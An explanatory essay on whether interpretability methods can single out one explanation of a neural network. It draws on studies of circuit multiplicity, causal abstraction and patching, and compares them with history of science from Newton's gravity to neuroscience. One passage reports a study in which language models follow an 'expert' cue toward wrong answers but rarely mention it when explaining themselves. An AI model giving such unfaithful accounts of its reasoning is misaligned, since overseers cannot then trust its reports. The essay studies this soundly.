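Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if different values of its parameters would produce different data, so that enough data would single out one value. For example, if someone can observe only the total of two numbers, no amount of data will show what the numbers are, because 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 both make 7. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one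 that passes a given set of tests for a given behaviour.

### A network with two pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit here is any subset of the two units. To test a circuit, we set the units outside it to zero.

| Circuit | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | Output for X = 0 with A forced to 1 | Output for X = 0 with B forced to 1 |
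|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits, "A only", "B only" and "A and B", match the network perfectly on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest doesn't settle which is right, because "A only" and "B only" tie, and it eliminates "A and B", the only circuit that describes the whole network. Forcing single units to 1 distinguishes them, because only "A and B" then gets every answer right. The completeness test for the Mary and John circuit would also reject the two smaller circuits.

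The general version needs three choices: the questions an explanation must answer, the explanations allowed to compete, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The score of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions q:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest L. When some explanation is perfect, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it. The questions to add are obvious in this network, but in a large one, a spare pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it.

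### Counting circuits

Méloux and colleagues investigated how many explanations pass the same tests in trained networks. They first trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a logic gate that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly.

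They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron in it. A neuron can allow more than one reading. Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "true", and AND if only activations above 1.5 do. The readings of connected neurons must be consistent with each other, which rules out some combinations, but the 85 circuits still had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 altogether.

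The explanations probably differ less than the total suggests, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection. But two explanations that use different logic gates would be enough to show that the tests can't determine how this network computes XOR.

### Matching interventions

These tests never changed a value inside the network to see whether the explanation predicted the result. Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed a much more demanding standard, called causal abstraction. Under this standard, a simple algorithm explains a network if intervening on a step of the algorithm and making the matching intervention on the network always give matching results. The researcher needs a map that specifies which activations correspond to each of the algorithm's variables.

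The usual intervention is an interchange, which gives a variable the value it would have had on another input. In the network, this is the patching that circuit researchers use, with a prediction attached. For example, one of Geiger and colleagues' tasks presents four items, and the right answer is "true" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. Writing the items as letters, one can test whether a network first works out if each pair matches:

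1. Run the network on A B C D. Neither pair matches, so the answer is "true".
2. Run it on E E F F. Both pairs match, so the answer is again "true".
3. Run it on A B C D again, but replace the activations that supposedly record whether the first pair matches with those from E E F F.

The algorithm now has a first pair that matches and a second that doesn't, so it predicts "false". If the network also switches to "false", it has given an answer it gave for neither original input. A rival algorithm might store the first item instead of the result of the comparison. Swapping that item would produce E B C D, in which neither pair matches, so the rival predicts "true".

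Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the outputs match after 90 of 100 swaps, the accuracy is 90%.

This test is better than checking outputs, and it would distinguish the circuits in the network with two pathways, but it did not single out one explanation of XOR. XOR can be written in several ways, including "(a or b) and not (a and b)" and "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for neurons that could hold their intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

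Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

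Language models are very different from these networks, and one result gives some reason to hope that they have fewer competing explanations. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models should have to show why, which seems fair.

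### When the map does the work

Most neurons have several meanings, so it is unreasonable to require that each variable have its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, therefore rotates the activation space, swaps some of the new coordinates with their values from another input, and rotates back. Training finds the rotation for which the most swaps produce the output that the explanation predicts. The rotation is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

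Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under certain conditions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. This is because the map can, in effect, run the algorithm itself. One condition is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so a complicated enough map can recover the whole input from the activations. Another is that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output, so the map can always find activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

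The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on networks that had not learned it. Using sentences like the one about Mary and John, they tried to align Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters with an algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet non-linear maps could still align them with the algorithm. The maps also reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights.

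Linear maps gave more sensible results, since their accuracy on the largest model rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But linear maps can also mislead. In the task with pairs of items, they made the results of the comparisons seem much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, although non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in all three.

In practice, every kind of map scored only about 50% for the algorithm that stores the first item, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to their non-linear maps being too small. More importantly, the map for Mary and John failed when they tested it on names that were not in its training data. It seems to have memorised particular names, much as a large probe can memorise which words are nouns, so testing on new names is an obvious safeguard. Sutter and colleagues still know of no principled way to decide how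 complicated a map may be, and they point out that researchers never settled the same question for probes.

Philosophers debated a similar problem about physical objects. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose the machine goes from state P to state Q and back to P. A rock warming in the sun also passes through a series of physical states. If we count its temperatures at noon and two o'clock as P and its temperature at one o'clock as Q, the rock has gone through the machine's states in the right order.

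David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a description of a machine also covers what the machine would have done in other circumstances, which Putnam's mapping ignores. He thought this requirement was still too easy to meet, so he also required the machine's state to have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system.

Interchange interventions test what would have happened otherwise, so they require much more than Putnam's mapping does. An unrestricted map can still get around Chalmers's requirement about parts by spreading every variable over all the neurons in a layer. An earlier form of causal abstraction gave each variable its own neurons, but researchers had good reasons to relax this requirement. Allowing only linear maps is a compromise that excludes the trivial mappings, but also anything a network actually stores non-linearly.

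### A patch that opens a new pathway

Linear maps can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that returns its input x. Its three hidden units have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. So the third unit carries the signal, the first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

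Suppose we run the network on 1, which gives activations (1, 0, 1), and patch in activations from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit changes the activations to (1, 0, 5) and the output to 5, as it should. Suppose we instead patch only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The two runs differ along this direction because of the first unit, and the patch spreads that difference equally over both units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as before, even though this patch didn't change the third unit, which normally carries the signal.

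Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. In the Mary and John circuit, the S-inhibition heads pass the name movers information about which position to avoid. Using distributed alignment search, the researchers found a direction for this information in an MLP layer between the two groups of heads. Patching along it reduced the logit gap between the names by 46.7%, although patching the entire layer increased the gap by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, patching reduced the gap by only 13.5%. If the model had really used the direction to carry this information, removing that part should have made little difference.

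The method had more success with the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Changing a direction there reduced the gap by 140.7%, so the wrong name came out ahead on average, and most of the effect remained after a comparable check. The method can therefore find a real direction, but its score alone doesn't show whether a given direction is real.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, defended the method in a 2024 reply. One of their arguments, as Méloux and colleagues summarise it, is that an explanation found this way is still useful because it predicts and controls what the model does. Makelov and colleagues also concede that their three-unit example is somewhat artificial, since describing its hidden layer in rotated coordinates turns the misleading direction into the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2 small, however, such a rotation would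 have to mix activations from different components, so it is harder to treat the two descriptions as equally good.

Méloux and colleagues think the two sides wanted different things from an explanation, which seems right. A direction that changes the output is useful to someone who wants to change the output, although the one in the MLP layer made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. But it would mislead someone about that layer if they wanted to know what GPT-2 small does without patching.

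### Saying what the evidence supports

Much of the trouble comes from drawing stronger conclusions than an experiment allows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose sorting claims with a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal questions. It has three rungs, which they illustrate with a language model that refuses harmful requests:

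- **Association.** Activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. A researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it.
- **Intervention.** Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This supports a claim about the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change will work against new ways of tricking the model.
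- **Counterfactual.** The model complied with one particular harmful prompt, and a certain change to its activations would have made it refuse. This is a claim about a single run, and extending it to others requires a model of how the network works.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without specially controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases, because a researcher can make the change, rerun the same prompt and see whether the model refuses. It is much harder to say what the model would have done if it had recognised the request as harmful, because the researcher would have to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm.

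The ladder is useful for challenging loose claims about probes and features. But as Joshi and colleagues accept, it doesn't help researchers choose between explanations on the same rung. For example, interventions support all 159 matches for XOR. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish. A new kind of experiment may shrink that set.

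Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions an experiment needs to support a causal claim. They borrow this norm from econometrics, where economists debate such assumptions openly. Researchers would say whether their claim is causal, name their strategy for identifying the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For patching, one assumption would be that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Stating that assumption wouldn't have revealed the problem in GPT-2 small, but readers would have known what to check.

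Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to see how far the field is from this norm. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them partially. Five did not separate a validation score, such as faithfulness, from the causal claim it was used to support, and three more separated them only in part. The remaining two, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, did separate them, and both were critiques of existing methods.

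This is thin evidence about the whole field. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person did all the initial coding. Two people later coded 30 papers and found no dedicated section in any of them, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers are unclear, but an unclear coding rule could also explain it. Their argument for disclosure doesn't depend on the count.

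### Ruling out explanations that fit anything

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the ones that would pass by chance.

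The paper's remedy is to run the same interpretability method on many copies of a network with randomised weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies).

If none of 100 copies matches the trained network's score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If five do, p is 6/101, or about 0.06, so the finding isn't significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

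Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than chance, but their accuracy was not significantly better than on 100 randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, it was significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since probes can read much of it from random representations too.

A test of this kind would catch Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps, which did perfectly on untrained models. It would not help much in choosing between contradictory explanations that fit the trained network but no random one. The paper itself calls the test a low bar.

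In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) sets a higher standard by scrambling the variable and leaving the model unchanged. The models were given multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert chose a particular wrong answer. In three language models, this cue made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common, but the models hardly ever mentioned the expert when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation that produced the explanation still used the cue.

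In the most promising case, a direction in the activations predicted the cue very well (R² of 0.95), and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a comparable random direction. Many researchers would have stopped testing at this point. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction the same way, but with the cue labels shuffled so that it could not represent which cue the model had seen. Intervening on this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Only the effect beyond this control counts as evidence about the cue, and here it was not enough.

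A fourth model passed on one measure, but Eftekharizadeh reports that the real intervention and its control changed that model by different amounts, which might account for the result. A failure doesn't prove that the model ignores the cue, since it could use the cue through another part of the network. The study is a single-author preprint, but its shuffled control is easy to copy, and a random-direction control would have missed a false positive.

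### Accepting more than one explanation

Perhaps researchers shouldn't expect a single explanation. Pluralists in the philosophy of science hold that several explanations of the same thing can be acceptable because they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues mention Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

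Pluralism works well when one account describes individual attention heads and another describes the overall procedure they carry out, because the two needn't compete. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by fixing both the behaviour and the kind of explanation, and they still found thousands of conflicting explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a middle position. It holds that researchers are free to choose what they want explained and what form the explanation should take, but that once they have chosen, which explanation is best is an objective matter. If several are equally good, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method happened to return.

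How much a tie between explanations matters depends on how someone plans to use them. In the network with two pathways, "A produces the behaviour" and "B produces the behaviour" predict the output equally well. But an engineer who believed the first and switched off A to stop the behaviour would find that it continued.

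## How have older sciences changed what they accept as an explanation?

Long before neural networks existed, people argued about whether being able to predict and control something is enough to explain it. Physicists have several times adopted a theory that lacked a feature they had expected every explanation to have, and neuroscientists have changed their minds about which parts of the brain an explanation should describe.

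### Attraction across empty space

*Understanding (in) Newton's Argument for Universal Gravitation* (Ducheyne, 2009) argues that Isaac Newton and the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens understood each other's theories of gravity but disagreed about what counts as a proper explanation. Huygens thought an intelligible account could assume only matter of various sizes, shapes and motions, not a tendency of bodies to approach one another. He attributed gravity to a fluid of tiny particles moving rapidly around the Earth. The particles tend to move away from the centre, so they push any body that doesn't circle with them inwards.

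Newton's *Principia* (1687) contained no such fluid. In modern notation, its law is that any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton used this to account for the orbits of planets and moons and for the tides, but he didn't explain how the Sun could pull on the Earth through empty space. Huygens admired the mathematics and called the idea of attraction absurd. Gottfried Leibniz publicly accused Newton of introducing an occult quality, the kind of hidden power that mechanical philosophers were trying to get rid of.

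Newton wrote in the *'General Scholium' from the Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy* (1729; first added to the Latin edition of 1713) that he hadn't found the cause of gravity and would not invent one. It was enough, he wrote, that gravity existed, followed the laws he had stated and accounted for the motions of the heavens and the sea. Descartes Agonistes' *How Facts & Problems Evolve when Natural Philosophies Change* (2020) sums up this account less carefully as "They just attract each other!" In private, Newton had told the theologian Richard Bentley that it was absurd to think one body could act on another across a vacuum with nothing in between.

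Newton defended partial explanations by distinguishing near causes from remote ones. Ducheyne quotes his comparison with a clock, in which someone can understand how the wheels drive each other without knowing why the weight that powers them is heavy. If that didn't count as understanding, nobody could explain anything without tracing its causes back to the first one.

Newton also had evidence against the proposed mechanisms. If a whirlpool of fluid carries the planets around the Sun, the time the fluid takes to go round must grow as the square of its distance from the Sun for a planet to sweep out equal areas in equal times. But it must grow as the distance to the power 3/2 to match the planets' observed periods. Fluid four times as far out would therefore have to take both 16 times and 8 times as long to go round.

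Another problem was that a fluid pushes on a body's surface, so a body's weight should depend on its shape and texture. Newton hung two equal wooden boxes on eleven-foot cords, filled one with wood, put the same weight of gold in the other, and set them swinging side by side. They kept time for a very long while. He compared nine materials this way and thought he would have noticed a difference of one part in a thousand. Weight seemed to depend only on the quantity of matter.

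Roger Cotes, who edited the second edition of Newton's *Principia*, noticed a gap in its argument for universal gravitation. Suppose two globes lie on a table, and an invisible hand pushes the first towards the second. An onlooker will say that the second globe attracts the first, and will wrongly conclude that the first must attract the second equally. This is a problem of identifiability, because the motion of one globe doesn't reveal its cause. Newton replied in a draft letter that a critic had to produce a contrary case, and not just say that one might exist. His reply didn't rule out a hidden cause like the hand.

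Huygens supplied the experiment that helped to decide the matter. Jean Richer had found in 1672–73 that a pendulum beating seconds had to be shorter at Cayenne, near the equator, than in Paris, so gravity seemed to be weaker there. Huygens attributed this entirely to the Earth's rotation. Newton held that every particle of the Earth attracts and that the rotating Earth bulges at the equator, so the attraction should also vary, making the total difference larger. Rotation alone would make a body about 0.35% lighter at the equator than at the poles, and Newton's theory gives about 0.43% for an Earth of uniform density. The real figure is about 0.53%. Reliable data were hard to collect, and researchers settled the question in Newton's favour only in the eighteenth century.

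By then most physicists had stopped asking for a contact mechanism, but Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915) later removed action at a distance. In this theory, matter curves space and time, bodies respond to the curvature where they are, and changes in it spread at the speed of light. In 2017, detectors picked up gravitational waves and gamma rays from the same collision of neutron stars, less than two seconds apart after a journey of about 130 million years. The theory satisfies half of Huygens's demand, because gravity no longer acts at a distance. Physicists have not revived the other half, that the cause must be particles pushing on one another.

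### Kelvin's models

Mechanical explanation remained an ideal for much of the nineteenth century. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, told an audience in Baltimore in 1884 that he was never satisfied until he could make a mechanical model of a thing. He said he didn't understand James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory of light because he couldn't make such a model of it.

Maxwell had started with a model of this kind. In 1861–62 he pictured magnetism as the rotation of tiny cells in an invisible medium, the ether. Neighbouring cells that turn the same way would rub against each other, so he placed small particles between them as idle wheels, like those in a set of gears. He then worked out how fast waves would travel through the medium if the cells were elastic. The result was within about 2% of the measured speed of light, and he concluded that light consists of waves in the same medium.

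In 1865 Maxwell derived his electromagnetic theory again from more general assumptions about energy and motion, without the cells and wheels of his earlier mechanical model. He later wrote that the model had shown only that some mechanism was possible, and that an infinite number of others would produce the same connections. The equations specified how electric and magnetic quantities depend on one another, but they couldn't determine which mechanism was responsible.

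Heinrich Hertz, who produced electromagnetic waves in his laboratory in the late 1880s, said that Maxwell's theory was Maxwell's system of equations. Kelvin kept looking for a mechanism behind the equations. At a celebration of his career in 1896, he described his most persistent efforts over 55 years with the word "failure". Kelvin's model would have been built from the ether, which Einstein's special theory of relativity made unnecessary in 1905.

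Maxwell probably would not have found his theory of electromagnetism the way he did without his mechanical model of cells and wheels. Physicists stopped requiring explanations to include mechanical models, but they had good reason to keep using them to develop new ideas.

### A new meaning for "intuitive"

Werner Heisenberg's first version of quantum mechanics (1925) was hard to picture. It represented an atom by tables of numbers for the light the atom could emit or absorb, and left out the paths of its electrons, which nobody had observed. Erwin Schrödinger, who published his own version the next year, wrote that he had been discouraged, even repelled, by the theory's difficult algebra and its lack of *Anschaulichkeit*, a German word that covers both "visualisability" and "intuitiveness". He described the electron instead as a wave, which physicists already knew how to think about.

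The two versions of quantum mechanics turned out to be mathematically equivalent, and most physicists found Schrödinger's easier to use. He had been drawn to it because its waves could be pictured, but this became difficult with more than one electron. The wave for a single electron occupies ordinary three-dimensional space, while the wave for the two electrons in a helium atom needs six dimensions. In 1926 Max Born proposed that the wave gives the probabilities of experimental results. This became the standard interpretation, and Schrödinger's equation succeeded without the picture that had attracted him to it.

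Heisenberg then challenged the demand that physicists be able to picture things like an electron's path. He opened his 1927 paper on the uncertainty principle by saying, in effect, that we understand a theory intuitively when we can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and have found no contradictions in it.

He illustrated this with an imaginary microscope. Light of wavelength λ can locate an electron only to within about λ. The light also gives the electron a kick of up to about h/λ, where h is Planck's constant, so its momentum becomes uncertain by that much. Multiplying the two uncertainties gives

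λ × h/λ = h.

Halving the wavelength makes the position twice as precise and the momentum half as precise. A reader who has followed this can predict roughly what will happen in other experiments without solving any equation. Heisenberg's definition favoured his own theory, which now met it, but a theory could still fail, for instance if nobody could say what it implied without a long calculation. De Regt's test of intelligibility is very similar.

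Physicists still use visualisation. De Regt and colleagues give the example of Feynman diagrams, which are drawings of particle interactions used in quantum field theory. They also find that most of the disciplines in their survey value theories that people can visualise, and they treat visualisation as one way, among others, to make a theory usable.

Physicists have found it harder to keep the requirement that causes act locally. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations between distant measurements that are stronger than a limit known as Bell's inequality, and experiments confirm them. Explaining these correlations by hidden properties that the particles carry, with no influence between the two sides, requires giving up the assumption that the experimenters' choice of measurement is independent of those properties. Superdeterminism rejects this assumption and holds that hidden variables fixed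 both the choice and the properties at the Big Bang. Researchers have used light from quasars billions of light years away to choose the measurements, which makes such a link seem far-fetched but does not strictly rule it out.

Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, uses de Regt's criteria to compare the options. He concludes that keeping the choice of measurement independent and accepting that the two outcomes can't be explained separately currently gives more understanding than superdeterminism does. A demand that general relativity satisfied for gravity is therefore in dispute again elsewhere in physics, and some physicists would still rather keep it despite serious drawbacks.

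### From single neurons to populations

Neuroscience has no fundamental theory comparable to these, so its standards have changed less abruptly. In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed "a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology" in five claims that he called dogmas. The first was that a description of how single nerve cells respond to and influence other cells is complete enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. He also suggested that perception depends on a fairly small number of active neurons, each standing for something about as complex as what a word stands for.

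This was a reasonable programme at the time. Researchers recorded from single neurons, and had found cells in frogs' eyes that responded to small moving spots and cells in cats' brains that responded to edges at particular angles. They explained such a cell by saying what it responded to.

Some behaviour didn't fit this approach. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues studied neurons in monkeys' motor cortex that responded most to reaches in one direction but also responded to reaches in many others. The difference between a neuron's activity and its average is roughly proportional to cos(θ − θᵢ), where θ is the direction of the reach and θᵢ is the neuron's preferred direction. A neuron that prefers 0 degrees responds identically to reaches at 60 degrees and −60 degrees, so you can't tell from its activity which reach the monkey is making.

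Several neurons together can. Suppose three neurons prefer 0, 120 and 240 degrees and the monkey reaches at 60 degrees, which none of them prefers. Their responses are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. If we draw an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, multiply it by the neuron's response and add up the results, we get

0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.5, 0.87) − 1 × (−0.5, −0.87) = (0.75, 1.3),

an arrow that points at 60 degrees. The direction is easy to read from the population and absent from every single neuron.

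As researchers learned to record from hundreds of neurons at once, many sought to explain the joint activity of a population. The older approach of studying individual neurons has still had successes, such as the 2005 report of neurons in human patients that responded to pictures of one particular person. De Regt and colleagues also describe models that explain the brain's robustness to injury by the overall pattern of its connections. Neuroscientists changed what counts as a sufficient description in much of their field, but never agreed on a single replacement.

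### Neuroscience on a microchip

Nobody can fully explain any brain, so it is hard to tell whether such changes are improvements. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on something people already understood, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections well enough to simulate it running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

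Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after an injury to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent with a processor. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the processor still got far enough to draw a game's first frame.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
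| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The figures add up to 3,511, one more than the stated number of transistors.)

The chip's transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two binary digits, and a game fails when it needs a circuit that no longer works. No transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong* or any other game. A neuroscientist who found 186 components that were each necessary for exactly one behaviour might conclude otherwise, because the obvious interpretation is that each component is specialised for that behaviour. Each result in the table is a correct causal finding about the chip, but it doesn't support that interpretation.

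The other methods did no better. Some transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as a neuron might be tuned to an edge, but none of the five examples Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting brightness. An algorithm sorted transistors into types by their connections, but the chip has only one physical type. Another analysis looked at which regions predicted activity in others. It correctly found that registers, the chip's small stores of data, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but for one of the games it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

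They also tried a population method, which summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time. Some patterns matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but finding them does little to show how the processor works, so moving from single units to populations didn't solve the problem.

Jonas and Kording could judge the results because they knew what a good answer looked like. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then, for example, adds two registers in its arithmetic unit and stores the result. Computer science students learn how gates carry out the addition and how transistors make up the gates. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy, even with complete and noiseless data.

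The experiment has limits, most of which Jonas and Kording acknowledge. A brain is not a processor, they used the methods naively, and they only simulated the games starting up. Each game also uses much of the chip at once. They think disabling transistors would have been far more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, or if they had known to look for an adder. Circuit researchers already try to isolate a narrow task, as Wang and colleagues did with the sentences about Mary and John, so the result doesn't apply directly to their work. It is still strong evidence against treating a list of necessary parts as an explanation.

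### Who is right about changing standards?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that each mature science works within a paradigm, which supplies its theories, methods and standards for a good solution. One of his examples was gravity. When physicists adopted Newton's theory, they stopped treating an appeal to innate attraction as a failure to explain. Kuhn called this a change in standards, neither a rise nor a decline. He added that Einstein's theory brought physics closer, in this respect, to the standards of Newton's predecessors.

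The two sides were less isolated than that description suggests, though it is fair about the direction of change. Ducheyne shows that Huygens could work through Newton's theory and find an observation on which it disagreed with his own. The two men shared enough standards to agree that a pendulum's length mattered. Kuhn himself later stressed that scientists in different camps share values such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity, although they weigh and apply them differently.

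In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), Stephen Toulmin called scientists' assumptions about what needs no explanation "ideals of natural order". For Aristotle, a cart stops when the horse stops pulling, so continued motion requires a cause. For Newton, a body left alone keeps moving in a straight line at a constant speed, so only a change in its motion requires a cause. The question about the planets then changes from what keeps them moving to what bends their paths, which a force towards the Sun explains. Toulmin's account explains why a demand for explanation can seem to disappear without anyone refuting it. Scientists judge the new ideal by how much it helps them explain, and that judgement takes time.

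In *The Intelligibility of Nature* (2006), the historian Peter Dear separates two aims of science, making sense of the world (natural philosophy) and being able to predict and do things (instrumentality). He points out that the two support each other circularly, because people believe a theory is true since its techniques work, and explain why the techniques work by saying the theory is true. Gravitational attraction fits his account, since physicists first accepted it for what it could do and only later came to find it natural. This example is also a reason for caution, because long familiarity with something useful can feel like understanding.

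De Regt agrees that standards vary but denies that this makes them arbitrary, because a theory either passes his test for a given community or doesn't. According to a review of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he examines nearly three centuries of physics and finds that mechanism and visualisability each helped scientists in some contexts but not in others. *From Explanation to Understanding* (De Regt, 2019) uses the chemical revolution to argue that his theory can also support judgements about what scientists ought to accept.

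Huygens is an awkward example for de Regt because he called attraction unintelligible, yet could reason with Newton's theory both qualitatively and in detail. Ducheyne concludes that de Regt and Dennis Dieks were wrong, in an earlier version of the account, to make understanding depend on finding the right virtues in a theory. One could reply that Newton's theory was intelligible to Huygens in de Regt's sense, whatever Huygens called it. If so, people have used "intelligible" for two separate demands, and Newton's theory met the demand that a theory be usable but not the demand that it rest on nothing mysterious.

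The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article raises a more worrying objection, that a just-so story invented after the fact could apparently meet all of de Regt's conditions for understanding. His account is the most useful of the four for judging whether scientists can work with a theory, but other evidence has to show that the theory describes what is really there. For gravity, much of that evidence came from measurements in new places.

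### Histories chosen to fit

Anyone can support almost any view of changing standards by choosing the right episodes. The cases of gravity and quantum mechanics are famous partly because the people who gave up an old demand on explanations succeeded. Historians have less reason to write about people who lowered their standards and made no progress. De Regt and colleagues say that their sketches of nine disciplines aim to highlight practices that the theory can account for.

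Scientists who insist on a mechanism are sometimes right, as the dispute over atoms shows. In the late nineteenth century, Ernst Mach and Wilhelm Ostwald thought that physics could relate heat, pressure and work without assuming unseen particles, while Ludwig Boltzmann insisted on a mechanical account in terms of molecules. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far a tiny grain suspended in water should drift if molecules were striking it. Jean Perrin's measurements a few years later matched the calculation, and Ostwald accepted that atoms exist.

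The episodes can't show, then, that demanding less is usually wise, or that it is usually foolish. They do show that at least three things can happen to a demand:

- Scientists may drop it, as they did with Kelvin's mechanical models and with the requirement that gravity be a push.
- They may redefine it, as Heisenberg did with "intuitive" and neuroscientists did when they began to describe populations.
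- Somebody may satisfy it later, as Einstein did for local action in gravity and Perrin for atoms.

People at the time often can't tell which of these is under way. In 1750 the demand for a local cause of gravity looked as obsolete as the demand for a push. It also matters why scientists gave up a demand. In the cases from physics, they did so because they already had a theory that predicted in detail things its rivals got wrong or didn't address, not merely because the demand was hard to meet.

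### How neural networks differ

Newton's law of gravitation was impressive because a short formula covered planets, moons, tides and pendulums. But correct predictions alone give little support to an explanation of a neural network, because anyone with the network's weights can already compute its output on any input exactly. The explanation has to be much simpler than the network, or predict something its author hadn't checked, such as the effect of a new intervention.

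Researchers can also read and change every activation. Newton couldn't remove the Sun to see what happened to the Earth, and he had no way to look for a cause of gravity between them, so his refusal to guess was sensible. A researcher who stops at "these components matter" has less of an excuse, because the data needed to go further are available. Still, this access may not be enough, since Jonas and Kording had the same access to the microprocessor and learned little about how it worked.

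Engineers designed the chip around parts such as registers and adders, so a correct explanation of it existed before anyone tried the methods of neuroscience on it. People also build neural networks, but nobody designs their trained weights, so a network may be more like a brain in having no neat hierarchy for researchers to find.

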